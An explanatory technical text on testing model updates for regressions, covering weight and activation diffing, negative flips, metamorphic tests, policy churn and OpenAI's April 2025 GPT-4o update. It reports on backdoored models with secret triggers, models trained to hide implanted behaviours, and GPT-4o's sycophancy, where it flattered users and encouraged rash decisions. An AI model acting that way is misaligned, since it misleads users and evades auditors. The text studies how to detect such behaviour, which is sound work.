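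### Why weights have no unaffected part

Subtracting the old model's weights from the new model's gives the weight difference, ΔW, which fully describes the update. But ΔW doesn't narrow down which outputs the update can affect. In a typical network, each layer combines all the outputs of the layer before it, so a change to almost any weight can affect every output. Applying the dependence rules therefore gives a slice that contains the whole model.

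One could build a policy where these methods would work better. Suppose a policy has two parameters, u and v, and picks up a red ball with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u + v)) and any other ball with probability 1/(1 + e^−u). An engineer who changes only v knows that the policy will treat blue balls exactly as before.

Training gives no such assurance. If u and v both start at 0, the policy picks up any ball with probability 0.5. Suppose a trainer gives a rating of −2 when the agent picks up a red ball. The update rule from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, with α = 1, lowers both parameters by 1. The probability for red balls falls to 0.12, as the trainer wanted, but the probability for blue balls also falls, to 0.27, even though the policy has a separate parameter for red balls and the trainer gave no feedback on blue ones.

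For a small update, calculus gives an estimate of the effect in any one context. If Δθ is the change in the parameters, then

Δ log π(a | c) ≈ ∇ log π(a | c) · Δθ,

where π(a | c) is the probability of action a in context c. The right-hand side multiplies each parameter's change by its influence on that action and adds up the results. In code, one statement either depends on another or does not. Here the effect is a matter of degree, and it is zero only if all the terms happen to cancel or vanish. The formula also saves no work, because computing the gradient for a context takes more computation than running the new model there.

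After a weight update, safe test selection would have to keep every test, since every test runs changed weights. Regression verification is decidable in principle for language models, because they accept only a limited length of text and two models could be compared on every possible context. But the comparison would almost always find a difference, because nearly any update moves most probabilities at least slightly. A looser standard might count a context as unaffected if the policy's preferred action stays the same, but training changes preferred actions in many states for no apparent benefit, which researchers call policy churn.

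For a policy, no short condition like "total = 50" or "i < 0" describes exactly where the two versions differ. Still, an update might leave traces that hint at where to look.

### Traces in a model's activations

Model diffing means finding and describing what differs between two models. Some methods examine the models' outputs, and others examine their internal workings. One internal method uses activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads.

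Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true or giving bad medical advice. These models came from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each fine-tuned model, they took 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and ran the first five tokens of each passage through the original and fine-tuned versions. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones and averaged the differences across passages at each token position.

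The researchers read the difference in two ways. The first converts it into the tokens it most resembles, which for the cake model included "Culinary". The second adds a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while the model writes. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote "a cozy cat coffee for the cat".

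Minder and colleagues tested how much these readings reveal by giving them to an AI agent and asking it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent, which could also send five prompts to both versions, identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models with the readings and 1% without them.

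This predicts where behaviour has changed, because a tester learns to ask about cakes from text that does not mention them. The readings sometimes also went beyond the subject of the training data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the agent reported a tendency to recommend extreme risks "even outside finance questions". Fine-tuning on such advice does make models misbehave more generally. But the readings without any prompts revealed the bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six models of this kind.

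The researchers suspect overfitting. Every training example had the same subject, so the model could do slightly better by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the difference from the activations, all three models tested predicted the training text less well, and two predicted unrelated text better. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5.

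Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects at once, left little or no trace in the activations. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for the updates developers make in practice. The warning applies to most feedback-driven updates of chatbots, because people rate conversations on many subjects and there may be no single subject to detect in the activations.

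*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) refines how differences are translated into words. It always uses the old model's output layer for the translation, so that differences between methods cannot come from that layer. The simplest translation treats a middle-layer direction as if it were already at the final layer. The paper tries instead to estimate what the direction becomes by the time it gets there. Fitting this estimate takes a lot of compute, but it depends only on the old model, so developers who compare many updates with the same starting model need to fit it only once.

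### Reading the weight difference

Another approach is to train a model to describe its own update. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small updates to a model, each of which gave it a hidden tendency to bring up a particular topic. One version, for instance, referred to American professional basketball only if the user's message began with a particular three-digit code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on 4,660 of these updates. With the adapter added, an updated model should answer correctly when asked what topic it was trained on.

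On the 100 held-out updates, the adapter's answers scored 4.76 out of 5. Asking the updated model 20 ordinary questions and guessing from its replies scored 1.38, unsurprisingly, since the questions did not contain the code. A second adapter, trained on updates that taught models about news events, scored 4.22 when summarising new events.

Neither adapter worked well on the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news updates and the news adapter 1.22 on topics, hardly better than asking the model without an adapter. Goel and colleagues attribute this to insufficiently varied training data and expect larger and more diverse sets to help. For now, training an adapter requires knowing what kind of change to look for and making thousands of examples of it.

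In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the code that activated the hidden interest. For each of five models, the adapters were right in 0 of 100 cases, which is no better than guessing among a thousand possible codes. The adapters could identify what had changed but not the contexts where it appeared, and a tester needs those contexts to compare the two versions side by side. The researchers suggest that recovering the code may be a harder problem, much as it is easier to see that a program can print "yes" than to find the password that makes it do so. Some triggers may be easier to find, however. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the weight difference can expose a trigger in a 32-layer model.

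A third method needs no training. **Singular value decomposition** splits a weight difference into simple pieces and ranks them by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input (v) and writes to one direction in its output (u), and σ measures its strength. If an update's main effect comes from the first piece, keeping only that piece should isolate the new behaviour.

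*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested this on 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, all trained not to admit to it. The method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents, but did little better than the baseline on models that had learned it from conversation transcripts. The 
second result is discouraging for feedback-driven updates, which also train chatbots on conversations.

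*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses the same pieces to monitor a model while it runs. It flags a prompt if the model's activations align unusually closely with one of the main directions of the update. This is the closest equivalent to dynamic impact analysis for weights, because it picks out the contexts that seem to exercise the change. In five models with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger), it caught the trigger every time. Subtracting the old weights clearly helped, since decomposing the new weights alone caught every backdoored response in two of the models but only 7%, 43% and 45% in the others.

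The success does not carry over to every task. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used features of this kind to separate harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless fine-tune, the harmful one scored higher only 57 to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers' own method did substantially better, so the weights held more information than these features captured.

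### Features that only one version has

A **crosscoder** compares the concepts that two models represent. It learns one list of features for both models, such as "the user asks for something harmful", and learns separately how each model represents each feature in its activations. If a feature is strong in the new model and absent from the old one, the update appears to have added it.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) applied this to a feedback-driven update by comparing Google's Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further using SimPO, a method that learns from preferences between responses. Among the features that distinguished the two models, those related to following instructions rose by 151.7%, those for handling several languages by 43.8% and those for safety by 32.8%. Features related to managing hallucinations, or made-up facts, fell by 68.5%,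 and those for self-reference by 44.1%.

A fall in features for managing hallucinations gives a tester reason to compare the two versions on obscure facts. The tester still has to check the outputs to establish whether the new version invents more facts.

Crosscoders can also report false differences. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites two known faults in the standard training method that can make an old concept look new. The method penalises strong features, which can shrink a feature's counterpart in one model to zero even though both models have the concept. It can also split a shared concept into two, one for each model. The paper also reports that the size of a feature's difference between the models, measured without running them on any data, did not correlate with how much the feature mattered to behaviour. The largest change inside a model therefore may not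 cause the largest change in its behaviour.

These readings can justify adding contexts to a comparison, but never leaving any out. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace faded towards the level of an unmodified model. One of the three models also learned the false facts noticeably less well, but the other two lost much less. An update can therefore change what a model says about cakes while leaving almost no trace.

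## When a difference counts as a regression

The edit to the online shop changed the delivery fee on an order of exactly 50. That change fixed a bug if the shop had promised free delivery from 50, but it is a regression if the shop had promised free delivery only above 50. Running the two versions again can't show which it is, because their outputs don't depend on what the shop promised. The tester has to check the change against the promise itself, or another standard outside the two versions.

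### What the developer meant to change

For code, an obvious standard is whether the developer intended the difference. Most edits are supposed to change something, so most differences are harmless. In *Testora*, Michael Pradel labelled a random sample of 164 differences that his tool had found in Python projects. Of these, 139 were intended, so a tool that reported every difference as a regression would have been wrong 85% of the time.

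Testora looks for the developer's intent in the pull request:

1. It shows a language model the edit and asks for tests, half of them ordinary uses of the changed functions and half corner cases.
2. It runs each test on the old and new versions. If the outputs differ, it runs the test again to rule out chance, then shortens it by removing lines from the end for as long as the difference remains.
3. It gives a language model the test, both outputs and what the developers wrote about the edit: the title, description, commit messages and discussion. The model then answers five questions. Is the difference noteworthy? Is it likely to come from randomness? Does the test use only public functions? Are its inputs legal? Does the new output match what the developer intended?

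The tool reports a difference only if it is noteworthy and repeatable, comes from legal use of public functions, and does not match the intent.

One pull request to the scientific library SciPy changed how a function for estimating entropy handles arrays internally. For the same 14 numbers, the function's output changed from 2.3588 to 2.5285. The pull request didn't mention a new way of calculating entropy, so Testora reported the difference, and SciPy's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. Another pull request's stated aim was to improve the precision of a different function, whose output changed from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. Testora classified that difference as intended.

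On the labelled sample, 55% of the differences that Testora classified as unintended were unintended, and it detected 67% of all the unintended ones. In wider use it found 30 pull requests with unintended changes that the projects' own tests had missed. Pradel reported the 13 regressions still in the latest code, and developers confirmed 11 and fixed 9. They left one confirmed bug unfixed because it was unlikely to occur in practice and the repair would have affected a lot of code.

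Only 19 of the 30 pull requests caused regressions, and the other 11 fixed a bug by accident. One was meant to make the data library pandas faster, but it also stopped a crash when users grouped a table by a column with missing values. So we can use the developer's intent to judge whether a difference was expected, but an unexpected difference may still be an improvement.

Comparing two versions also cannot reveal a change that should have happened but didn't. *PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library that checks web addresses. An edit was supposed to make it accept file addresses that name no host. The new version accepts them if they begin with "file" but still rejects them if they begin with "FILE". The old version rejected those too, so a differential test shows no difference for the uppercase addresses.

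PatchGuru uses a language model to turn a pull request into explicit checks on both versions of the code. Some checks require the versions to agree, others require them to differ in a particular way, and others describe new behaviour. On 400 recent pull requests, PatchGuru gave 39 warnings, 24 of them correct, while Testora gave 22 warnings, 7 of them correct. In 7 of PatchGuru's 24 correct warnings, the code behaved well but the developer's description of it was wrong, so even a written statement of intent is not a fully reliable standard for identifying regressions.

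*Verification-Aided Regression Testing* (Pastore, Mariani and colleagues, 2014) introduced an older tool, VART, which uses developers' tests to infer which changes were intended. VART runs the old version's tests and notes properties that hold every time, such as "the number of items bought is never negative". Some properties hold only because of which tests were run. If no test buys more than seven items, for example, "fewer than eight items" will also hold. VART therefore keeps only the properties it can prove for the old version, up to a limit on how often loops repeat. It then runs the developers' tests for the new version and drops any property that these tests break, assuming the developers meant to break it. If the new version violates a remaining property, VART reports a regression.

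In one of the paper's examples, a function returns 1 if a product is available and 0 if it is not, and the shop adds up the results to count its available products. An edit makes the function return −1 for products no longer in the catalogue, and the developer adds a test that expects −1. That test removes the property "the function returns 0 or 1". But the developer forgot about the count, which now falls by one for every discontinued product. The new test would not remove a property such as "the count is never negative", which would fail on the new version.

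Pastore and colleagues tried VART on six regressions that existing test suites had missed, in programs of 200 to about 5,000 lines. It found five, with at most one false alarm per case. The sixth was in error-handling code, and VART had no properties to check there because none of the tests used erroneous inputs.

A feedback-driven update rarely comes with a comparable statement of intent. A user who corrects the gridworld agent in two states has specified what it should do in those states but not in any others. A user who gives a chatbot's reply a thumbs-down has specified even less, because they haven't indicated what was wrong with it.

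### Right before, wrong after

If every input has a known correct answer, the standard is simple. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a **negative flip** if the old model classified it correctly and the new model gets it wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the share of all N test inputs that are negative flips:

NFR = (number of inputs with old right and new wrong) / N.

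Suppose an update raises a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 92%, and 3% of inputs go from right to wrong. For 1,000 inputs, the counts are:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 |

The update corrected 50 answers and broke 30, for a net gain of 20. The accuracy figures show only the net gain, which would be the same if the update had corrected 20 answers and broken none, or corrected 100 and broken 80. A user who relied on one of the 30 broken answers has a worse product, even though average accuracy improved.

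Papers use different denominators. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate, which divides the NFR by the rate we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated. In this example, the relative rate is 0.03 / (0.90 × 0.08), or about 42%.

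Negative flips can occur even when an update leaves accuracy unchanged. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences go each way, replacing one classifier with the other turns about 5.2% of answers from right to wrong and as many from wrong to right. Even replacing AlexNet, an early image network, with a far more accurate one produced 3% negative flips.

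Developers can reduce the rate of negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for differing from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. In one experiment, this cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the new model's error rate only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that negative flips can affect even inputs that the old model classified with high confidence. Testers therefore cannot look for them only where the old model was unsure.

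How far an update moves an answer can help predict whether the update broke it, but this depends on the task. Sheng and Lu studied updates to open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, looking for correct answers that became wrong. After one update, a model that had correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth answered "howler monkey" instead. The researchers tested whether measures of disagreement between the two versions helped predict such flips better than the new model's confidence alone. These measures helped most often on harder mathematics and on code, while confidence was the strongest predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. No measure was best for every task or every update.

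Any method that ranks contexts by how strongly two versions disagree can mislead, because the largest disagreement may not be the most harmful. The gridworld study partly avoids this problem because it measures differences in reward, which already includes a standard for which behaviour is better.

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers also use negative flips to measure the damage done by training on people's preferences. This works for chatbot tasks that have right answers, such as arithmetic, but not for requests like advice about a quarrel with a friend.

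### Rules that stand in for right answers

Testers can sometimes judge a model without knowing the right answer to every input. They can check a **metamorphic relation**, which is a rule about whether and how the output should change when the input changes in a particular way. For example, adding an extra space to a film review should not change the label a sentiment classifier gives it, but inserting "not" may need to reverse that label.

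Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, use such rules to compare versions of a text classifier. Their tool applies ten relations to a set of labelled examples and stores the results as a fixed set of test pairs. It then measures how often each version satisfies each relation, counting only the examples whose original form both versions classify correctly, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the comparison. If the pass rate falls by more than a chosen threshold, the tool flags a regression, and it blocks the release if the relation is important enough. Only the original inputs need labels from a person.

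The trial covered nine combinations of dataset and relation and three successive updates: retraining, compression into a smaller model, and storing the weights at lower precision. The 27 reports contained 16 flagged regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Compression caused the most, and lower precision caused only one.

In the most striking case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73% on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. But on the 7,513 examples that both versions got right, the share of answers that stayed the same when extra spaces were added to the input fell from 69% to 45%. This is a regression only if the standard is stability, and stability alone is not a sufficient standard. A classifier that gave every input the same label would pass every test of this kind, so a high pass rate in a weak old version may not be a sign of quality.

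Testers can check code by running it. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compares two code-writing models by having each attempt every task ten times. It runs unit tests on the programs, checks them for faults such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and compares speed and memory use when both models produce a correct program.

These standards often conflict. After developers fine-tuned the model CodeLlama on exercises in the programming language Kotlin, its share of incorrect Python programs fell by 2 percentage points on one set of tasks, but its share with syntax errors rose by 13. Abbassi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5-turbo with its successor GPT-4o and found that logical errors fell by 4 points on short algorithmic problems but rose by 12 on tasks that resemble everyday software work. On the everyday tasks, missing imports or declarations also rose by 52 points.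 These models are all old, but the difficulty remains. A programmer may be able to fix a missing import in a few seconds, while the same fault can stop an automated pipeline, so the programmer and the person running the pipeline could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same update.

Companies that build products on somebody else's model can write their own standard, which *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls a production contract. It might require that all JSON output be valid, that at least 95% of generated database code pass its tests, and that no generated code contain a known security flaw. The company tests each requirement with a separate group of prompts, so that a gain in one area can't hide a failure in another, and holds back the update if any group falls short.

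Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on seven of Anthropic's Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Results for database and authentication code were mostly stable between models, but formatting results varied. One model wrapped its output in extra data, another wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some added explanations when the prompt had asked for code only. Formatting rules are easy to check automatically, and breaking one can stop the software that reads the output from working. But the same prompt sometimes passed in one run and failed in the next, and the researchers set their pass marks by intuition. Such a contract also covers only what its author thought to include.

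### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When an update is trained on people's feedback, asking those same people whether they prefer the new version is an unreliable test for regressions, because the update was trained to win their approval. If they rate an undesirable behaviour highly, training will produce more of it and their ratings will go up.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of candid replies and 70% of flattering ones. If an update raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to 50%, the overall thumbs-up rate rises from 61% to 65%. The training signal and users' ratings both improve, and neither shows that the model has become less honest.

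OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known example. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, one of two accounts the company published, appeared on 29 April 2025 and explains that the update was supposed to make the model's default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". It attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

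The second account, from 2 May, describes the training. The update included a reward signal from users' clicks, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users' clicks can favour agreeable replies, which probably made the shift larger. In some cases the model's memory of a user also made the sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

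The update then went through several kinds of review:

- **Offline evaluations** covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
- **Safety evaluations** concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Besides the few who felt that something was off, some were concerned about its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.
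- **A/B tests**, the trials with a small share of users, compared their clicks, their preferences between side-by-side replies and their patterns of use.

The evaluations and A/B tests favoured the update, but a few testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it on the strength of the test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

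### Would a differential test have caught it?

Differential testing would probably have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's update. The change affected the model's default personality, so it should have shown up in many conversations. If OpenAI had replayed a sample of real conversations through both versions, it would probably have found many pairs of replies in which only the new version flattered the user or encouraged a rash decision. Nobody would have needed to think of sycophancy beforehand, as they would to build an evaluation for it. OpenAI also had a written standard to judge the replies against, because its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

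However, OpenAI had already compared the two versions. Its A/B tests included side-by-side comparisons in which people picked the reply they liked better, and the results favoured the update. Adding more pairs, or more strongly contrasting ones, would not have helped if people had kept judging that way.

The developer's intent would also have been an unreliable standard. OpenAI wanted to change the model's personality, so a tool like Testora might have classified warmer and more supportive replies as intended. Flattery can also seem harmless in one reply and become a problem only over weeks of conversation, and comparing single replies cannot reveal this. Comparing the old and new versions also would not have shown any sycophancy that the old version already had.

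A differential test would probably have exposed the change, but it is much less certain that it would have stopped the release. Someone would have had to judge the paired replies against the Model Spec instead of by which was more pleasant, and the company would have had to give that judgement more weight than the A/B results. Paired replies might at least have been harder to dismiss than a tester's feeling that something was off. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B results look good, and to add sycophancy tests to its review.

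Tests for sycophancy need to define it carefully. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes two cases in which a model changes its answer after a user objects. In the first, the model abandons a correct answer although the user has offered no new information. In the second, it corrects a wrong answer after the user supplies evidence. An update that makes a model change its answers less often may have made it less sycophantic, more stubborn or both. To tell which, a judge needs to check whether the original answer was right and what the user said against it.

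## Disagreement between two policies

We can tell whether two versions of an ordinary program differ on an input by comparing their outputs. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, and an update can change these probabilities a lot or a little, in common or rare contexts, with or without affecting the score. Which context the two policies differ most in can therefore depend on how we measure the difference.

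### In one state

The simplest test checks whether both policies give the highest probability to the same action. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) call a state where two policies choose different actions a **disagreement state**.

This test ignores how strong the preferences are. **Total variation distance** takes them into account. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, the distance in state s is

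W(π, π′ | s) = ½ Σₐ |π(a | s) − π′(a | s)|,

where Σₐ adds up the differences over all the actions. The result is the amount of probability that the update moved from some actions to others. It runs from 0, when nothing moved, to 1, when the policies have no action in common. If each policy always takes its preferred action, W is 1 in every disagreement state and 0 everywhere else.

In the starting state of the small gridworld board, the update lowered the probability of moving forward from 0.7 to 0.4 and raised the probability of turning right from 0.3 to 0.6. W is therefore ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Two other possible updates show how the tests can come apart:

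| Old policy (forward / right) | New policy (forward / right) | Preferred action changes? | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.60 | Yes | 0.30 |
| 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.51 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.55 / 0.45 | No | 0.44 |

If the probability of turning left changes from 0.51 to 0.49, the state counts as a disagreement state because the most likely action has changed, even though the agent behaves almost exactly as before. A change from 0.99 to 0.55 doesn't count because left is still the most likely action, although the agent now turns right 45 times in 100 instead of once.

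W is also the smallest possible share of runs in which the two versions act differently. Suppose both versions use the same random number between 0 and 1, and each moves forward if the number is below its own probability of moving forward. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, they act differently only when the number is between 0.4 and 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. If they draw separate random numbers, they act differently 54% of the time. Most of that disagreement is chance, since two runs of the old policy differ 42% of the time.

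### Across many states

To compare whole policies, we can average W over states:

W̄(π, π′) = the average of W(π, π′ | s), with s drawn from d.

Here d is a distribution over states, and the measured disagreement can depend heavily on which distribution we choose. Suppose a gridworld has fifty squares and an update changes the agent's behaviour in one corner square. The old version always walked out of the corner, but the new version turns left there for ever. A normal run takes ten steps, and one run in ten enters the corner, on its fifth step.

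If d gives every square equal weight, the policies disagree in 2% of states. If d weights squares by how often the old policy visits them, the figure is 1%, because only one of the 100 steps in its ten runs is in the corner. The new policy gets stuck in the corner in one run out of ten and stays there until the 70-step limit. As a result, 66 of the 160 steps in its ten runs are in the corner, and weighting squares by its visits raises the disagreement to 41%.

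All three figures are correct, so a statement such as "the policies disagree in 2% of states" means little without the distribution behind it.

We can also measure disagreement by the difference in expected return, V(π′) − V(π). This measure requires a reward function and may bear little relation to W. On the small board, the update with W = 0.3 raised or lowered the expected return depending on γ.

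### Policy churn

Training changes an agent's preferred actions much faster than most practitioners assumed. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari video games. One agent, DoubleDQN, estimates a **Q-value** for each action, which is the return expected from taking that action now and following the agent's policy afterwards. Its preferred action is the one with the highest Q-value.

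Schaul and colleagues studied two agents, DoubleDQN and R2D2, which have different networks and training methods. They compared each agent with a copy one gradient update older, on states sampled from the agent's stored experience. A gradient update is one adjustment of the network's weights, which for DoubleDQN uses a batch of 32 recorded moves. On average, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and about 6% for R2D2. The researchers had asked more than fifty practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

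Much of this change brings no improvement. Late in training, each update still changed about 5% of preferred actions, although performance had levelled off and, in Pong, the agent was arguably already playing perfectly. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, DQN changes its preferred action in the average state about a million times.

Most of the agent's switches were between buttons that do different things, but different actions can still lead to the same score. An agent can go up and then left or left and then up, and while it is falling it may not matter which way it tries to move. Close Q-values also contribute to churn, and a training method that widens the gaps between them reduced it substantially. Schaul and colleagues think the main cause is noisy updates combined with a deep network in which every update can affect every state. When they froze most of the network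 and trained only a linear part, churn fell sharply.

Churn makes a raw list of differences hard to use. Suppose an engineer compares two versions on 10,000 recorded states, and a trainer's feedback has changed the preferred action in 20 of them, as intended. At the late-training rate, churn from a single gradient update would add about 500 more changes, so fewer than 4% of the listed differences would be ones the trainer asked for.

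DiffTestGen's remedy of rerunning every test would not shorten the list, because these policies always take their preferred action and each rerun gives the same 500 differences. The differences are real, but they are unrelated to the feedback and may not affect the score. A feedback-driven update usually involves many gradient updates, and the list does not simply grow by 5% with each one, because a later update may restore a preference that an earlier one changed.

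Researchers disagree about whether churn is harmful. Schaul and colleagues found that it helps agents explore. In many games, DoubleDQN still learned well without the random moves that developers normally add for exploration, but its performance often collapsed when the researchers also removed most of the churn from its behaviour.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found churn in several other training methods and viewed it less favourably. They define churn as a change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the training batch. Changes in estimated values alter the policy, which in turn alters the next value estimates, so errors can build up. PPO, one of the methods they studied, limits how far an update can shift the probabilities of the actions in its batch. Churn can push the probabilities past that limit in other states,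 where the limit is not enforced.

Tang and Berseth added a penalty for changing outputs outside the batch, and this usually improved performance. With a network four times the normal width, the penalty raised PPO's average score on a simulated four-legged walker from 3,014 to 4,917. But on one of six maze tasks, a version of the penalty lowered the average score from 30 to 27.

The two findings are compatible if agents need some churn but produce far more than they need. In support of this, Schaul and colleagues found that an agent kept most of churn's benefit for exploration even when its acting policy changed only about once every 1,000 updates.

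### What a disagreement costs

The **performance difference lemma** connects disagreements in individual states to the change in return. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for any two policies,

V(π′) − V(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average of A_π(s, a),

with states s drawn from the new policy's visits and actions a from the new policy.

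A_π(s, a) is the old policy's advantage, Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s). It measures how much the agent gains or loses by taking action a once and then going back to the old policy. Visits are discounted, so a state the agent reaches at step t has weight γᵗ. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) over an endless run, which explains the factor at the front.

The proof follows one run of the new policy. On average, the advantage at step t equals

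rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ),

which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. If we multiply each of these by γᵗ and add them all up, every V_π term after the first cancels with its neighbour. What remains is the new policy's return minus V_π(s₀), the return that the old policy would have expected from the same start.

We can check this on the small board without discounting, by adding up the advantages along the run. The old policy's value is 1.95. Moving forward leads to a return of 1.5, so its advantage is −0.45, and turning right leads to a return of 3, so its advantage is 1.05. The new policy takes these actions with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, so its average advantage is 0.4 × (−0.45) + 0.6 × 1.05 = 0.45. Both versions behave identically after the first step, so later steps contribute nothing. The total matches the actual rise in return,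 from 1.95 to 2.4.

Now take two updates to a policy with γ = 0.99, so that 1/(1 − γ) is 100. Wherever the versions have the same action probabilities, the average advantage is zero, and only the disagreements matter:

| | Share of visits with a disagreement | Average advantage there | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A | 20% | 0 | 100 × 0.20 × 0 = 0 |
| Update B | 0.5% | −4 | 100 × 0.005 × (−4) = −2 |

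Update A might make the agent go up and then left where it used to go left and then up. Update B might make the agent occasionally walk past a blue ball worth 4 points. A list of disagreement states, weighted by visits, would contain forty times as many entries for A as for B, but only B does harm. A person watching randomly sampled visits from B would need to see about 140 to have an even chance of seeing a disagreement.

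The lemma gives a total, which can hide regressions just as a classifier's overall accuracy can. If an update gains 2 points in 1% of visits and loses 4 points in another 0.5%, the return does not change.

The advantages also depend on whose rewards we use. An agent's Q-values reflect the rewards it trained on, so a disagreement with zero advantage under those rewards may still matter a great deal to the user.

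The lemma also uses the states that the new policy visits, while the developer usually has recordings of the old one. If the old policy reached the states affected by update B in 0.1% of its visits instead of 0.5%, the loss calculated from its recordings would be 0.4 instead of 2. *Muesli* (2021) points out that performance can fall when a new policy spends more time in a state where it had no training.

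Kakade and Langford also prove a lower bound on the change in return that can be calculated without knowing which states the new policy visits. It uses two quantities: the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states the old policy visits, and the largest absolute value of their average advantage in any single state. If the second quantity is 4 in this example, the bound guarantees only that the return will not fall by more than about 792.

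### Rare disagreements in a language model

Language models might have the same churn problem as the Atari agents. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) notes that developers of language models use much smaller batches for reinforcement learning than for the earlier stages of training. Small batches are one source of the noise that Schaul and colleagues blame for churn.

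In the best direct comparison, however, most of the model's choices barely changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a language model before and after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The team took the trained model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. At every token, it gave both versions the same preceding text and compared their next-token probabilities.

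The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like total variation, is symmetric and has a fixed maximum. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions after training with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL, a more restrictive method. Training the model to imitate set answers spread the changes much more broadly, so this sparsity is not a general property of fine-tuning.

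The few large differences had a big effect on performance. The team let the original model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the trained model's choices. As they replaced more tokens, the original model gradually gained the benefit of the training. Replacing a similarly small number of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices brought performance back down to the original model's level. These updates resemble update B, except that the rare disagreements helped.

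A tester could not find the high-divergence positions from the words alone. "The" was among the most common words at those positions, but the two versions barely differed at most of its occurrences. Divergence was higher on average near the beginning of a solution, where the model chooses an approach, but large differences also occurred sporadically throughout.

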